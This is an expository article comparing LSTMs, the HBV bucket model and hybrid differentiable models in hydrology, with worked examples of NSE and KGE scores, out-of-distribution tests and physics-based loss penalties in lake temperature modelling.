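# Does built-in physical knowledge help models generalize? Evidence from hydrology

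## Predicting river flow and testing models outside their data

A rainfall-runoff model is a computer program that uses weather records for an area of land to estimate how much water its river carries. Water managers use these models to forecast floods, plan supplies and estimate how a warmer climate will affect both. For decades hydrologists wrote them as equations for snow, soil water and groundwater. In the 1990s they also began to train neural networks that contain no hydrology, and since about 2018 networks trained on hundreds of basins at once have often predicted flow much better than the equations. River flow has therefore become a test case for a general question about machine learning: does building some knowledge into a model, instead of leaving everything to the data, help when the model is used in conditions unlike those of its training? Such built-in knowledge is called embedded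 structure, and such conditions are called out-of-distribution.

### The task and the water balance

The unit of land is the basin, or catchment, which is all the ground that drains to the point on a river where a gauge measures the flow. For each day, the model takes the weather averaged over the basin (precipitation, temperature, and often sunshine and humidity) along with fixed properties such as slope, soil and forest cover, and predicts the flow at the gauge. Hydrologists often express that flow as a depth in millimeters, as if the water were spread over the whole basin, so they can compare it directly with rainfall. Every model also needs some memory of past weather, because January's snow may reach the river in April and a storm produces more runoff on wet ground than on dry ground.

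Whatever else happens in a basin, its water has to add up:

$$P - E - Q = \Delta S$$

Here P is precipitation, E is evaporation (including the water that plants give off), Q is river flow and ΔS is the change in water stored as snow, soil moisture and groundwater. If 1,000 mm falls in a year, 550 mm evaporates and 400 mm leaves by the river, then storage has grown by 50 mm. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, states this balance as the first law that any basin model must obey, adding a term for groundwater that crosses the basin's boundary.

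The law of conservation of mass is exact, but it does not determine how rain divides between evaporation and the river, or how long the water takes to arrive. Modelers fill these gaps with assumptions that may be wrong, such as that a groundwater store drains at a rate proportional to the water it holds. *What Role Does Hydrological Science Play in the Age of Machine Learning?* (Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2019 list of hydrology's unsolved problems, which still included the question of what the laws at basin scale are. Measurement errors also cause problems. If the rain gauges read 10% low, a model that conserves water exactly will still have too little water in it.

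Hydrology is useful for this question in large part because it combines one certain law with many doubtful assumptions. Most other fields where people build knowledge into models have only doubtful assumptions.

### Shared data and a moving climate

Hydrology also has plenty of public data. *The CAMELS data set* (Addor, Newman and colleagues, 2017) completed a collection of 671 basins across the contiguous United States where human activity has altered the flow very little. Each basin comes with daily weather from three sources, twenty years of continuous flow records (1990 to 2009) and attributes in six classes: topography, climate, streamflow, land cover, soil and geology. In 62 basins, however, two estimates of the drainage area differ by more than 10%, and an error in area directly causes an error in the water balance because the area is used to convert measured flow into a depth. Many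 studies therefore report results for a subset of 531 basins with clearer boundaries. Researchers in Britain, Australia and other countries have since built their own CAMELS datasets, and Caravan, which combines such data in one format, has grown to more than 20,000 catchments.

Even long records cover few of the conditions a basin could experience. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a rough calculation using six quantities to describe a basin's condition: rain, temperature, evaporative demand, and the water in soil, snow and groundwater. Dividing each into ten levels gives a million combinations. Forty years of daily data contain 14,610 days, so they can cover at most 1.5% of these combinations. This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many of the combinations, such as deep snow in great heat, hardly ever occur. But as the climate changes, models increasingly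 have to make predictions for conditions that were rare or absent in the record.

Hydrologists have run three types of model on these data. Purely data-driven models are usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), neural networks that process the weather day by day and carry a memory from one day to the next. Process-based models use equations for water storage and flow, with a few parameters that modelers calibrate against measured flow. A widely used example is HBV, which has stores for snow, soil water and groundwater. In hybrid models, a neural network sets HBV's parameters, and the combined model is trained as a whole to match measured flow.

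### How hydrologists score a simulation

Two scores dominate the literature. The older is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency:

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q_{\text{sim},t} - Q_{\text{obs},t})^2}{\sum_t (Q_{\text{obs},t} - \bar{Q}_{\text{obs}})^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared errors of the simulated flow, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from predicting the observed average every day. A perfect simulation scores 1, predicting the average every day scores 0, and the score has no lower limit.

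Suppose a river carries 1, 2, 9 and 4 mm on four successive days, and a model predicts 2, 2, 7 and 4 mm. The errors are 1, 0, −2 and 0, and their squares add up to 5. The observed average is 4 mm, and the squared deviations from it add up to 38. So NSE = 1 − 5/38, or about 0.87.

Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, pointed out a weakness of this score. Timing errors keep the correlation between simulated and observed flow below 1, and in that case the simulation with the highest NSE is one that varies less than the real river. Calibrating on NSE thus tends to produce floods that are too small. They proposed an alternative, the Kling-Gupta efficiency, built from three separate comparisons:

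$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + (\alpha-1)^2 + (\beta-1)^2}$$

The first term, r, is the correlation between simulated and observed flow, α is the simulated standard deviation divided by the observed one, and β is the simulated mean divided by the observed mean. All three equal 1 in a perfect simulation. For the four days above, r is 0.99, α is 0.66 and β is 0.94, which gives a KGE of about 0.66. The timing is nearly perfect and the total volume is close, but the simulated river rises and falls too little, which the NSE of 0.87 barely reflects.

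Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019) showed in *Inherent benchmark or not?* that NSE and KGE scores should not be read on the same scale. Predicting the average flow every day gives an NSE of 0 but a KGE of 1 − √2, or about −0.41, so a model with a slightly negative KGE still improves on the average. They also added a constant amount to measured flows and scored the result as if it were a simulation. In a steady river, an extra 0.45 mm a day gave an NSE of −0.95 and a KGE of 0.61. In a very erratic one, an extra 0.7 mm a day gave an NSE of 0.96 and a KGE of 0.03. The scores reverse because NSE measures a bias relative to the variability of the river's flow, while KGE measures it relative to the mean flow.

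Studies mostly report the median score over all their test basins. On that measure, LSTMs long outscored process-based models by a wide margin, but the gap is now small for ordinary years in gauged basins. Xia's newest process-based model, which has 35 parameters per basin and no neural network in its daily calculations, reached a median NSE of 0.863 in Britain and 0.765 in the United States in years kept out of training. A standard LSTM with the same inputs reached 0.869 and 0.751. Averages of three LSTMs stayed ahead of the corresponding average of Xia's models, though by no more than 0.012. With differences this small, we cannot learn much about the value of built-in physical structure from scores under these conditions.

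### Four ways to leave the training data

Hydrologists usually start by training a model on some years of a basin's record and testing it on other years from the same basin. Harder tests change something besides the years.

The mildest of these tests moves the model to new basins. In *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*, Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023) randomly divided the CAMELS basins into ten groups, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every basin had been tested. They regard this ungauged basin test as interpolation in space, because a randomly withheld basin usually still has training basins nearby. For the ungauged region test, they divided the country into seven continuous regions and withheld one at a time. They regard this as extrapolation, and as the better imitation of conditions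 in the parts of South America, Africa and Asia where public flow records are scarce.

A third kind of test measures how well a model simulates floods larger than those it was trained on, and it may use the same basins. Hydrologists leave the largest floods out of training, often those above a chosen return period (the average number of years between floods of at least that size), and then run the model on them. Li and colleagues warn that a fitted model's predictions may level off above the largest flow in its training record.

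The fourth shift is a change of climate, and there are two ways to test it. In a differential split-sample test, researchers calibrate the model on one climate, for example a run of wet years, and evaluate it on another, such as a run of dry years. Measurements exist for both periods, but the contrast can be no larger than the historical record contains. In a perturbation test, researchers raise the input temperature by a few degrees, keep the other inputs the same, and examine how the simulated flow responds. They can make the change as large as they like, but they have no measured flow to compare with the result.

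### Accuracy, loss of accuracy and plausibility

When a study reports that a model "generalizes well", it may mean any of three things: that the model is accurate after the shift, that it has lost little accuracy on the way, or that its output responds to changes as a real basin would. These come apart more easily than one might expect. Take two models with invented scores:

| Model | Median NSE, familiar basins | Median NSE, new region | Loss |
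|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.07 |

A is the better choice for forecasting in the new region. But B's score fell by less than half as much, and if another shift of the same size lowered each score by the same amount again, B would score 0.51 and A 0.46. The drop in score can therefore help indicate how models would perform in conditions beyond the test. It is a poor measure on its own, though, because a model that always predicted each basin's observed average would score 0 both before and after the shift.

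Real scores show a similar pattern. In *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lima, Deck and colleagues (2024) trained a network to turn runoff into river flow around the world and compared it with an established physics-based model. The network's median NSE was 0.64 in unfamiliar years and 0.34 in unfamiliar basins, compared with 0.56 and 0.30 for the physics-based model. The network was more accurate in both tests, but its score fell slightly more between them. However, Lima and colleagues took the physics-based flows from an existing product and did not recalibrate that model for each test, so its drop probably reflects harder test basins more than any failure to transfer. Comparing the two drops would be informative only if both models had undergone the same change in training and the same test.

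A model can score well and still be physically implausible. Li and colleagues fitted two simple models to the same artificial flow record. One conserved water and reached an NSE of 0.97. The other sent 15% of its incoming water to a drain that was missing from its output, yet still reached 0.93. Their benchmark therefore tests behavior directly. For example, warming the air by 3 °C without changing the rain must lower runoff, and a storm must not change the flow on the days before it.

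The 22 process-based models in that benchmark passed 76% of their checks, and the seven AI-based models passed 74%. Six of the seven AI-based models also had built-in physical structure: one was a hybrid built on HBV, and five were training stages of a single network that conserves water by design. The similar pass rates therefore don't show that pure learning does as well as physics. The only plain LSTM failed 6 of the 11 checks that could be run on its output, though one model is weak evidence about LSTMs in general. The process-based models' failures on 24% of their checks do show that physical equations don't guarantee a physically realistic response.

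### The two hypotheses

Feng and colleagues expect hybrids to show "some advantages in extrapolation" over both LSTMs and existing process-based models because hybrids have "stronger structural constraints". In an LSTM, information about a basin's soil, slope and weather mixes at almost every step of the calculation, so training can produce relationships that hold only among the training basins. In a hybrid, the fixed properties of a basin can affect the flow only through HBV's parameters, and the water can move only along HBV's paths. For example, a parameter that raises evaporation over the years must lower the river's flow. Training therefore has to find a simpler relationship between landscape and behavior, which is more likely to hold elsewhere. This reasoning also depends on the network's rule for choosing parameters working in places outside its training, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

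The opposing view is that large, diverse datasets help models generalize more than built-in physical knowledge does. Nearing and colleagues point to an experiment in which an LSTM predicted flow in basins absent from its training data more accurately, on average, than traditional models that hydrologists had calibrated on those basins. The LSTM had far less built-in theory than the traditional models and several orders of magnitude more adjustable parameters. They conclude that traditional models fail in new places because their theory is bad, and that their structure "actively hurts us".

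Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, explain the mechanism in terms of the training envelope, the range of conditions that the training data support. If the training set includes a very humid basin, a record storm in a drier basin may lie well within that range, so the model does not have to extrapolate. In their experiments, accuracy kept rising as they added basins, up to the full 531. They also report that, as far as they know, every attempt to add physics to a properly trained LSTM of streamflow has made it less accurate. The qualification "properly trained" is important because, of 150 recent LSTM papers they surveyed, 122 used models trained on single basins. Improving such a poor baseline with a physical constraint is very weak evidence that the constraint would help a properly trained model.

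The argument from bad theory seems weaker than the argument from data. It counts against the particular assumptions in older models, and Xia's scores suggest that better assumptions can close most of the gap without giving up structure. It also doesn't apply to the water balance, which follows from conservation of mass. The argument from the training envelope is harder to answer, because models may not need to extrapolate to a new basin that has training basins all around it. It is less clear whether they need to extrapolate to a withheld region or a warmer climate. A basin that warms may come to resemble one that is already hot, but it keeps its own soils, slopes and seasonal daylight. If Feng and colleagues are right, the advantage of structure should grow as the tests move from new basins to new regions and then to conditions that no training basin has experienced. If the data are what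 matters, the advantage should shrink as the training set covers more of the world.

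## The LSTM, the bucket model and the hybrid of the two

Both hypotheses concern what training can do to a model, so this section explains what each model calculates. The example is a spring day when 20 mm of rain falls at 4 °C on a basin that still has snow and whose soil is half full of water. The LSTM, HBV and the hybrid calculate the river flow for that day in very different ways.

### The LSTM

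The LSTM receives the day as a list of numbers. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, used 32 of them: five weather variables (precipitation, solar radiation, highest and lowest temperature, and vapor pressure) and 27 fixed properties of the basin. Their network also carries two lists from one day to the next, each with 128 entries. The cell state, c, is the long-term memory. The hidden state, h, is the part of that memory that affects today's flow and tomorrow's calculation. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, write the daily update as six equations:

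$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here x is the day's input, and training adjusts the numbers in W, U and b. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, tanh converts it into one between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate f sets the fraction of each cell's content that is kept from the previous day. The cell input g is the new content that could be added, and the input gate i sets how much of it enters each cell. The output gate o sets how much of each cell passes into the hidden state.

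This gives the model a memory. Suppose, for example, that training has made one cell behave like a store of snow (the numbers are invented). Over the winter, the input gate lets in new content on snowy days, raising the cell's value to 2.4. The output gate stays near 0, so the cell has almost no effect on the predicted river flow. On a warm spring day, the forget gate is 0.8 and nothing new enters, which leaves 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92 in the cell. The output gate rises to 0.9, and the cell's entry in the hidden state becomes 0.9 × tanh(1.92), or about 0.86. A cell needs a forget gate closer to 1 to hold its content for longer. With the gate at a constant 0.99, it still has about 40% of its content after 90 days, but at 0.9 it has almost none.

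A linear output layer then converts the hidden state into flow:

$$q_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

If the snow cell has a weight of 3 mm, it adds about 2.6 mm to the day's flow. Every entry of h lies between −1 and 1, so the flow can never exceed b plus the sum of the absolute weights. This limit is the LSTM's prediction ceiling.

No variable in these equations represents water. In the example, the cell lost 0.48 of its content and the river gained 2.6 mm, but no rule connects the two figures. Lees et al., in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, tested whether trained cells still hold information about soil water and snow. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*, caution that a correlation between a cell and such a quantity would not guarantee what the cell means or how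 the cells are physically related.

With 32 inputs and 128 cells, the equations contain about 82,600 adjustable numbers, and the same values are used for every basin. Training on ordinary squared error would give the most weight to large, humid rivers, where flows are biggest and so are the errors. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues therefore add 0.1 to each basin's standard deviation of flow, square the sum, and divide the basin's squared errors by the result. An error of 1 mm then counts as 4 in a dry basin with a standard deviation of 0.4 mm, and as 0.04 in a wet one with a standard deviation of 4.9 mm.

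### HBV

Sten Bergström began developing HBV at the Swedish Meteorological and Hydrological Institute in the early 1970s, when a model run took about half a day. Seibert and Bergström (2022) recall in *A retrospective on hydrological catchment modelling* that hydrologists disagreed at the time over whether to put everything they knew into a model at once or to start simply and add what proved necessary. The second approach produced HBV, a short chain of stores, often called buckets. Water from the spring day passes through them in order. The equations below follow *Teaching hydrological modeling with a user-friendly catchment-runoff-model software package* (Seibert and Vis, 2012), and the parameter values are invented.

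Snow comes first. Below a threshold temperature, precipitation joins the snowpack. Above it, snow melts in proportion to the excess:

$$M = C_{\text{melt}} \, (T - T_{\text{threshold}})$$

If the threshold is 0 °C and each degree above it melts 3 mm a day, a day at 4 °C melts 12 mm. If we ignore the little meltwater that the snowpack can hold back, the soil receives 20 mm of rain and 12 mm of melt, or 32 mm in all.

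The wetness of the soil determines how much of that water passes through to the groundwater:

$$\frac{\text{recharge}}{\text{rain} + \text{melt}} = \left(\frac{S}{FC}\right)^{\beta}$$

S is the water in the soil, FC is the soil's capacity, and β sets the shape of the curve. With 100 mm in a soil that can hold 200 mm, and β equal to 2, a quarter of the incoming 32 mm passes through and the other 24 mm stays in the soil. On nearly saturated soil, almost all of the same storm's water would pass through. This is how HBV represents the difference between rain on dry and wet ground.

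Evaporation also depends on soil water. It equals PET, the water that the air could take up from an unlimited supply, when the soil is wet enough, and falls in proportion when it is drier:

$$E = PET \times \min\left(\frac{S}{FC \times LP},\ 1\right)$$

LP is the fraction of capacity below which the soil limits evaporation. If LP is 0.8 and PET is 1.6 mm, 1 mm of the 100 mm in the soil evaporates.

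The recharge enters an upper groundwater store, which leaks slowly into a lower one. Both stores feed the river:

$$Q = K_2 S_{\text{lower}} + K_1 S_{\text{upper}} + K_0 \max(S_{\text{upper}} - UZL,\ 0)$$

Suppose that after recharge and leakage the upper store holds 30 mm and the lower one 100 mm. With K₁ at 0.1, the upper store releases 3 mm, and with K₂ at 0.02, the lower one releases 2 mm. The upper store is also 5 mm above the threshold UZL, here 25 mm, so with K₀ at 0.3 it releases another 1.5 mm of fast flow. The total is 6.5 mm, which a last step spreads over the following days to allow for travel time along the river.

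Of the 20 mm of rain, 1 mm evaporated and 6.5 mm left the stores for the river. The remaining 12.5 mm matches the increase in water held in the snow, soil and groundwater since the day before. Changing any parameter would change how much water goes to each of these destinations, but not the total.

### A store with no upper limit

The rule for outflow matters most for extreme floods, and a single store can show how it works. Suppose the store holds 100 mm of water and releases 10% of its content each day. After 20 mm of rain it holds 120 mm, releases 12 mm and keeps 108 mm. If no more rain falls, it releases 10.8 mm the next day and 9.7 mm the day after, so the outflow declines gradually, as a river's flow does after a storm.

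If 300 mm of rain falls instead, the store holds 400 mm, releases 40 mm and keeps 360 mm. Every further 10 mm of rain raises the day's outflow by 1 mm, so the outflow has no upper limit. This holds even if the modeler calibrated the release rate on nothing larger than the 20 mm storm, because the formula applies the same rate however full the store is.

A linear store can produce a flood of any size, but it may still underestimate the one that occurs. In this example, 90% of the water stays in the store on the first day, whereas a steep basin with thin soils might release most of a 300 mm storm within hours.

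### How the hybrid works

Modelers usually calibrate HBV separately for each basin, by trying many parameter values and keeping those that best reproduce the measured flow. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues calibrated a version with 14 parameters per basin this way. This method can't provide parameters for a basin without a gauge, which has no measured flow to match. In *From calibration to parameter learning* (2020), Tsai, Feng and colleagues proposed an alternative called differentiable parameter learning. A single neural network, trained on all the basins together, takes the properties and weather of any basin and outputs the parameters of a process-based model for that basin.

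Feng, Liu and colleagues applied the method to HBV and also altered HBV itself. Their LSTM takes in 35 fixed properties of the basin and daily precipitation, temperature and PET, and it outputs parameters for HBV instead of flow. HBV then uses those parameters to process the same three weather variables.

The hybrid runs 16 copies of HBV and averages their flows. All 16 receive the same weather but have different parameters, so together they can represent a basin whose soils and slopes vary. Averaging the copies gives a different result from running one copy with average conditions. If half of a basin has soil at 90% of capacity and the other half at 10%, then with β equal to 2 the two halves pass on 81% and 1% of their rain, or 41% on average. A uniform soil at 50% would pass on 25%.

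Each copy has 13 parameters, and two more control the delay along the river, so the network outputs 210 values in all. Eleven of the 13 are static, meaning that they keep one value throughout the simulation. They include the soil's capacity, the melt rate and the release rates of the stores. The other two may change every day:

$$\text{recharge} = \min\left(\left(\frac{S}{FC}\right)^{\beta_t},\ 1\right) \times (\text{rain} + \text{melt})$$

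$$E = \min\left(\left(\frac{S}{FC \times LP}\right)^{\gamma_t},\ 1\right) \times PET$$

The original HBV includes the exponent β but not γ. On the spring day, with a β of 2, the half-full soil passed 8 mm of the incoming water to the groundwater and kept 24 mm. If the network sets β to 1 that day, the same soil passes on 16 mm and keeps 16 mm. The network can therefore vary the basin's response with the season or the recent weather, but recharge can never exceed the water that arrived, and evaporation can never exceed PET.

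Feng, Liu and colleagues give physical reasons for these two choices. HBV has no growing season, although roots and leaves take up more water in summer, and its deep groundwater does not affect how much rain runs off. Errors in the PET formula may matter too. They advise against letting more parameters vary, because the network could then bypass the physics and turn the model into another LSTM. Even two parameters that vary daily can compensate for faults elsewhere in the equations.

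### Training a network through the equations

Nobody has measured the correct β for a basin, so the network has no target values for its outputs. It has to learn them from errors in river flow, and this is why HBV's equations must be differentiable. Training repeatedly adjusts each weight W in the network in the direction that reduces the loss L, which measures the error in the flow Q. For a single parameter θ, the chain rule of calculus gives that direction:

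$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q} \cdot \frac{\partial Q}{\partial \theta} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta}{\partial W}$$

The first factor follows from the loss, and the last can be computed for any neural network. The middle factor is the rate at which the simulated flow changes with one of HBV's parameters, so the computer has to be able to differentiate HBV.

The single store illustrates the calculation. It held 120 mm after the rain and released a fraction k = 0.1 of it, or 12 mm. Suppose the gauge recorded 15 mm. The squared error is 9, and its derivative with respect to k is 2 × (12 − 15) × 120 = −720. The negative sign means that a larger k would reduce the error, and k = 0.125 would give exactly 15 mm. Training passes this derivative back through the network and adjusts the weights so that the network outputs a somewhat larger k for this basin and others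 like it. In the full model, today's parameters also affect the stores for weeks. Software such as PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, tracks these effects automatically.

The melt rule has a sharp corner at the threshold temperature, where no derivative exists, but it has one on either side. Shen, Appling and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable modeling to unify machine learning and physical models and advance Geosciences*, explain that this is enough for training. They also explain why older methods would not work. Evolutionary searches and similar algorithms can hardly handle more than a few dozen parameters, whereas an LSTM in hydrology may have about 500,000 weights. Estimating derivatives by changing one weight at a time would take 10,001 model runs for a single adjustment, even in a network with only 10,000 weights.

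Training therefore requires measurements of river flow only. As it calculates flow, the hybrid also calculates other quantities, such as snow, soil water, groundwater and evaporation, whereas a plain LSTM trained on flow predicts only flow.

These extra quantities can be wrong even when the simulated flow is right, because different parameters can produce the same flow. A store of 120 mm that releases 10% a day and a store of 60 mm that releases 20% a day both give the river 12 mm on the first day. A few dry days would distinguish them, because the first flow would fall by 10% a day and the second by 20%, but some other pairs of parameters are harder to separate. Feng, Liu and colleagues compared the simulated evaporation with estimates based on satellite data. The median correlation was 0.85 for the hybrid with two daily parameters and 0.79 for an unmodified HBV whose parameters also came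 from a network. This agreement is encouraging because evaporation was not used in training, but the satellite estimates also come from a model, and any reasonable simulation would share their strong seasonal cycle.

### Accuracy in familiar basins

Feng, Liu and colleagues trained their models on 671 American basins with data from 1980 to 1995 and tested them on the same basins from 1995 to 2010. These are the median scores with one weather dataset, known as NLDAS:

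| Model | Median NSE |
|---|---|
| Unmodified HBV, parameters from a network | 0.628 |
| Modified HBV, static parameters from a network | 0.694 |
| Modified HBV, β and γ varying daily | 0.715 |
| LSTM | 0.722 |

The hybrid came within 0.01 of the LSTM's score while conserving water and using fewer weather variables. With another weather dataset, Daymet, the hybrid scored 0.732 and the LSTM 0.748. In gauged basins, HBV's structure reduces accuracy only slightly once a network sets the parameters and the modelers have revised the equations.

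The modified version of HBV with static parameters accounted for about three quarters of the improvement over unmodified HBV. Daily parameters, which give the network the most freedom, added only 0.021. They were still needed to match the LSTM, because no version without them exceeded 0.705. HBV's original structure seems to have been too rigid in at least two ways, and letting parameters vary daily corrected the smaller part of the problem.

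Like Xia's scores, these come from familiar basins and provide little evidence about which hypothesis is right. But the two models have very different structures and nearly equal accuracy under familiar conditions, which makes their results under harder conditions easier to interpret.

### What each model can and cannot represent

Some differences between the models follow from their equations, whatever the training data.

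Freedom from physics helps when the rainfall record contains errors. Where rain gauges regularly read low, an LSTM can learn to output more water than it received, while HBV and the hybrid remain short of water. Their parameters can partly make up for the shortage by reducing evaporation. The version of HBV that Seibert and Vis describe also multiplies snowfall by a correction factor, but the hybrid's equations include no such factor for rain or snow. The LSTM's freedom can also make it lose or create water when the record is correct.

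HBV has a different weakness when intense rain falls on dry ground. In a desert, such rain may run off the surface before it can soak in. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out that HBV has no direct path from the rain to the river, because all the water has to pass through a store. If 100 mm falls on soil holding 20 mm out of a possible 200 mm, and β is 2, only 1 mm goes on to the groundwater stores and the soil absorbs the rest. The hybrid can lower β for the day, but only within limits that its designers set in advance. With a β of 1, it would pass on 10 mm, which may still be far too little. The LSTM doesn't have to route water through a store, so it can learn flash floods directly if its training data contain enough of them.

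For very large floods, the positions are reversed. The LSTM cannot predict flows above a certain limit, while HBV and the hybrid can release as much water as the rain supplies.

Another advantage of HBV's stores is their long memory. In the setup of Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, the LSTM predicts each day's flow from 365 days of weather, so a drought two years earlier cannot affect the prediction. HBV's stores have no such cutoff. A store that releases 0.1% of its water a day would still hold almost half of it after two years. But it is doubtful that HBV uses this capacity well, because it represents groundwater very simply. In their later study of ungauged regions, Feng and colleagues suspect that HBV's linear stores cannot represent long-term changes in groundwater, and they note that the LSTM's memory may also be too short to do so.

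The same study describes the hybrid as a neural network that can learn only the functions that HBV permits. This restriction excludes many absurd functions, such as one in which the river gains water from nowhere, but also some correct ones, including one that produces the flash flood on dry ground. Whether the restriction helps outside the training data depends on which kind of function the unrestricted network would have learned.

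### Where knowledge can enter a model

Setting parameters is only one way to combine a network with hydrological equations, and the order of the parts makes a large difference. Some modelers run a process-based model first and let a network correct its output. Feng, Liu and colleagues cite a result in which an LSTM used this way was as accurate as an LSTM alone. They avoided this arrangement because a network that runs last can override everything the equations produced. In their hybrid the equations come last, so the predicted river flow always satisfies them.

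The division between physics and data is also less clean than the models' names suggest. The hybrid uses hydrology outside its own equations, since its PET input comes from a formula based on temperature and latitude. Even the choice of a plain LSTM reflects a judgment about rivers. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues consider the design promising for basins because its memory cells resemble the stored quantities in a traditional model. In their own variant, only the basin's fixed properties control the input gate. This assumes that the landscape affects which cells take in new information but does not change from day to day.

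Modelers can add knowledge to a model in five places. The last column of the table shows what remains of that knowledge when the model is used in conditions unlike its training data.

| Where knowledge enters | What modelers add | What holds for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Quantities calculated from theory, such as PET, or the flow simulated by a process-based model | No guarantee, because the network may use the extra input in any way or ignore it |
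| Simulated training data | Examples generated by a process-based model, including weather that has not occurred | Fewer inputs are unfamiliar, but the network also learns the simulator's errors |
| Loss | A penalty during training for implausible output | No guarantee, because the penalty applies only to the examples used in training |
| Architecture | Network calculations that obey a rule whatever the weights, as in the MC-LSTM, which must conserve water | The rule holds for every input, even when the input data are wrong |
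| Process equations | The stores and flows of a model such as HBV, with parameters set by a network | Conservation of water holds, and so do the designers' other assumptions, correct or not |

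## Physics added through inputs, simulated data and the training loss

Physical knowledge added through the inputs, simulated training data or the loss does not change the form of the network's calculations, so it can encourage physical behavior but not guarantee it. Some of the clearest evidence about loss penalties and simulated data comes from studies of lakes, which store heat much as basins store water.

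### A penalty for breaking a law

Jia, Willard and colleagues (2020), in *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, trained an LSTM to predict the water temperature at each depth of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from daily weather. They wanted its predictions to conserve energy: the change in the lake's stored heat, ΔU, should equal the heat that enters minus the heat that leaves. Their loss adds a penalty to the ordinary error:

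$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} \max\left(\left|\Delta U_t - (F_{\text{in},t} - F_{\text{out},t})\right| - \tau,\ 0\right)$$

The first term is the root-mean-square error of the predicted temperatures, in °C. The second averages the daily energy gap over the T ice-free days, after subtracting a tolerance τ of 24 watts per square meter. The tolerance allows for errors in the weather data and for small heat flows that the formulas leave out, such as those through the lake bed. The weight λ, here 0.01, sets how much the second term counts toward the loss.

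If the gap is 54 watts per square meter every day, the penalty is 0.01 × (54 − 24) = 0.3. Training will remove this penalty only if doing so raises the temperature error by less than 0.3 °C. The network may therefore break the law where doing so fits the measurements better.

A larger λ would enforce the law more strictly, but the energy formulas are incomplete. In *Physics Guided RNNs for Modeling Dynamical Systems*, an earlier version of the work, Jia, Willard and colleagues (2018) found that accuracy improved as they raised λ from 0 to 0.02 but was poor when λ was extremely large.

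A penalty also covers only the law that its designers wrote down. Water in a lake should become denser with depth, yet the network with the energy penalty still often placed denser water above lighter water. Jia and colleagues had to add a second penalty for this, which cut the violations to about 0.2% of pairs of neighboring depths.

### Why the law may fail on new inputs

Once training ends, the penalty no longer acts. The network predicts from its weights alone, and nothing checks the result.

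A made-up case shows what can go wrong. Ignore changes in storage, so that a basin's yearly runoff y must equal its rain minus evaporation, x. Suppose the network has learned

$$y = 3000 \tanh\left(\frac{x}{3000}\right)$$

and that x never exceeded 500 mm in training. At 500 mm, the formula gives 495 mm, and in drier years it is closer still. If the penalty tolerates a gap of 5 mm, it is zero for every training example, so it provides no reason to adjust the weights. At 2,000 mm, the same formula gives 1,748 mm, and 252 mm of water has disappeared. Countless functions obey the law over the training range, and the penalty cannot separate those that also obey it elsewhere from those that don't.

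Modelers can reduce this problem by applying the penalty to days without measurements, or even to invented weather, because the penalty requires inputs but no measured outputs. Guglielmo, Montessori and colleagues (2024), in *Can physical information aid the generalization ability of Neural Networks*, therefore compare a physical penalty to data augmentation, the practice of adding altered examples to a training set. On this view, the penalty's value outside the original data depends on which extra inputs the modelers choose.

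In the test years of the lake study, the penalized network had a smaller energy gap than the plain LSTM but a larger one than the calibrated process-based model. Jia and colleagues had applied the penalty over the entire study period, including the weather of the test years, so the result shows that the penalty worked on inputs it had covered but provides little evidence about unfamiliar weather.

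### Pretraining on a simulated lake

A conservation law is only a small part of what scientists know about lakes. The General Lake Model (GLM), a widely used process-based model, also simulates how sunlight penetrates the water, how layers mix and how the surface loses heat. To transfer this knowledge to the network, Jia and colleagues ran GLM with default parameters for every day from 1980 to 2014. They first trained the network to reproduce GLM's output, a stage called pretraining, and then continued training it on real measurements. The simulation was rather poor, with an error of 2.95 °C on Lake Mendota.

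Their training set held 8,037 temperature measurements from 1980 to 1991 and 2003 to 2014, and they tested on 5,121 from the years in between. Most lakes have far fewer measurements, so they also trained on random subsets, repeating each test ten times. The 2018 paper includes every combination of penalty and pretraining, which makes it possible to separate the two gains:

| Network | Error with 2% of the measurements (°C) | Error with 20% (°C) | Error with 100% (°C) |
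|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 2.31 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Penalty only | 2.16 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| Pretraining only | 1.65 | 1.42 | 1.39 |
| Both | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.38 |

Pretraining produced most of the improvement. With 2% of the measurements, or about 160, pretraining alone lowered the error by 0.66 °C, while the penalty alone lowered it by about 0.15 °C. Adding the penalty to a pretrained network lowered the error by another 0.06 °C, which is hard to distinguish from chance because the results of the ten repetitions had a standard deviation of about 0.17 °C. With all the measurements, even pretraining lowered the error by only 0.10 °C.

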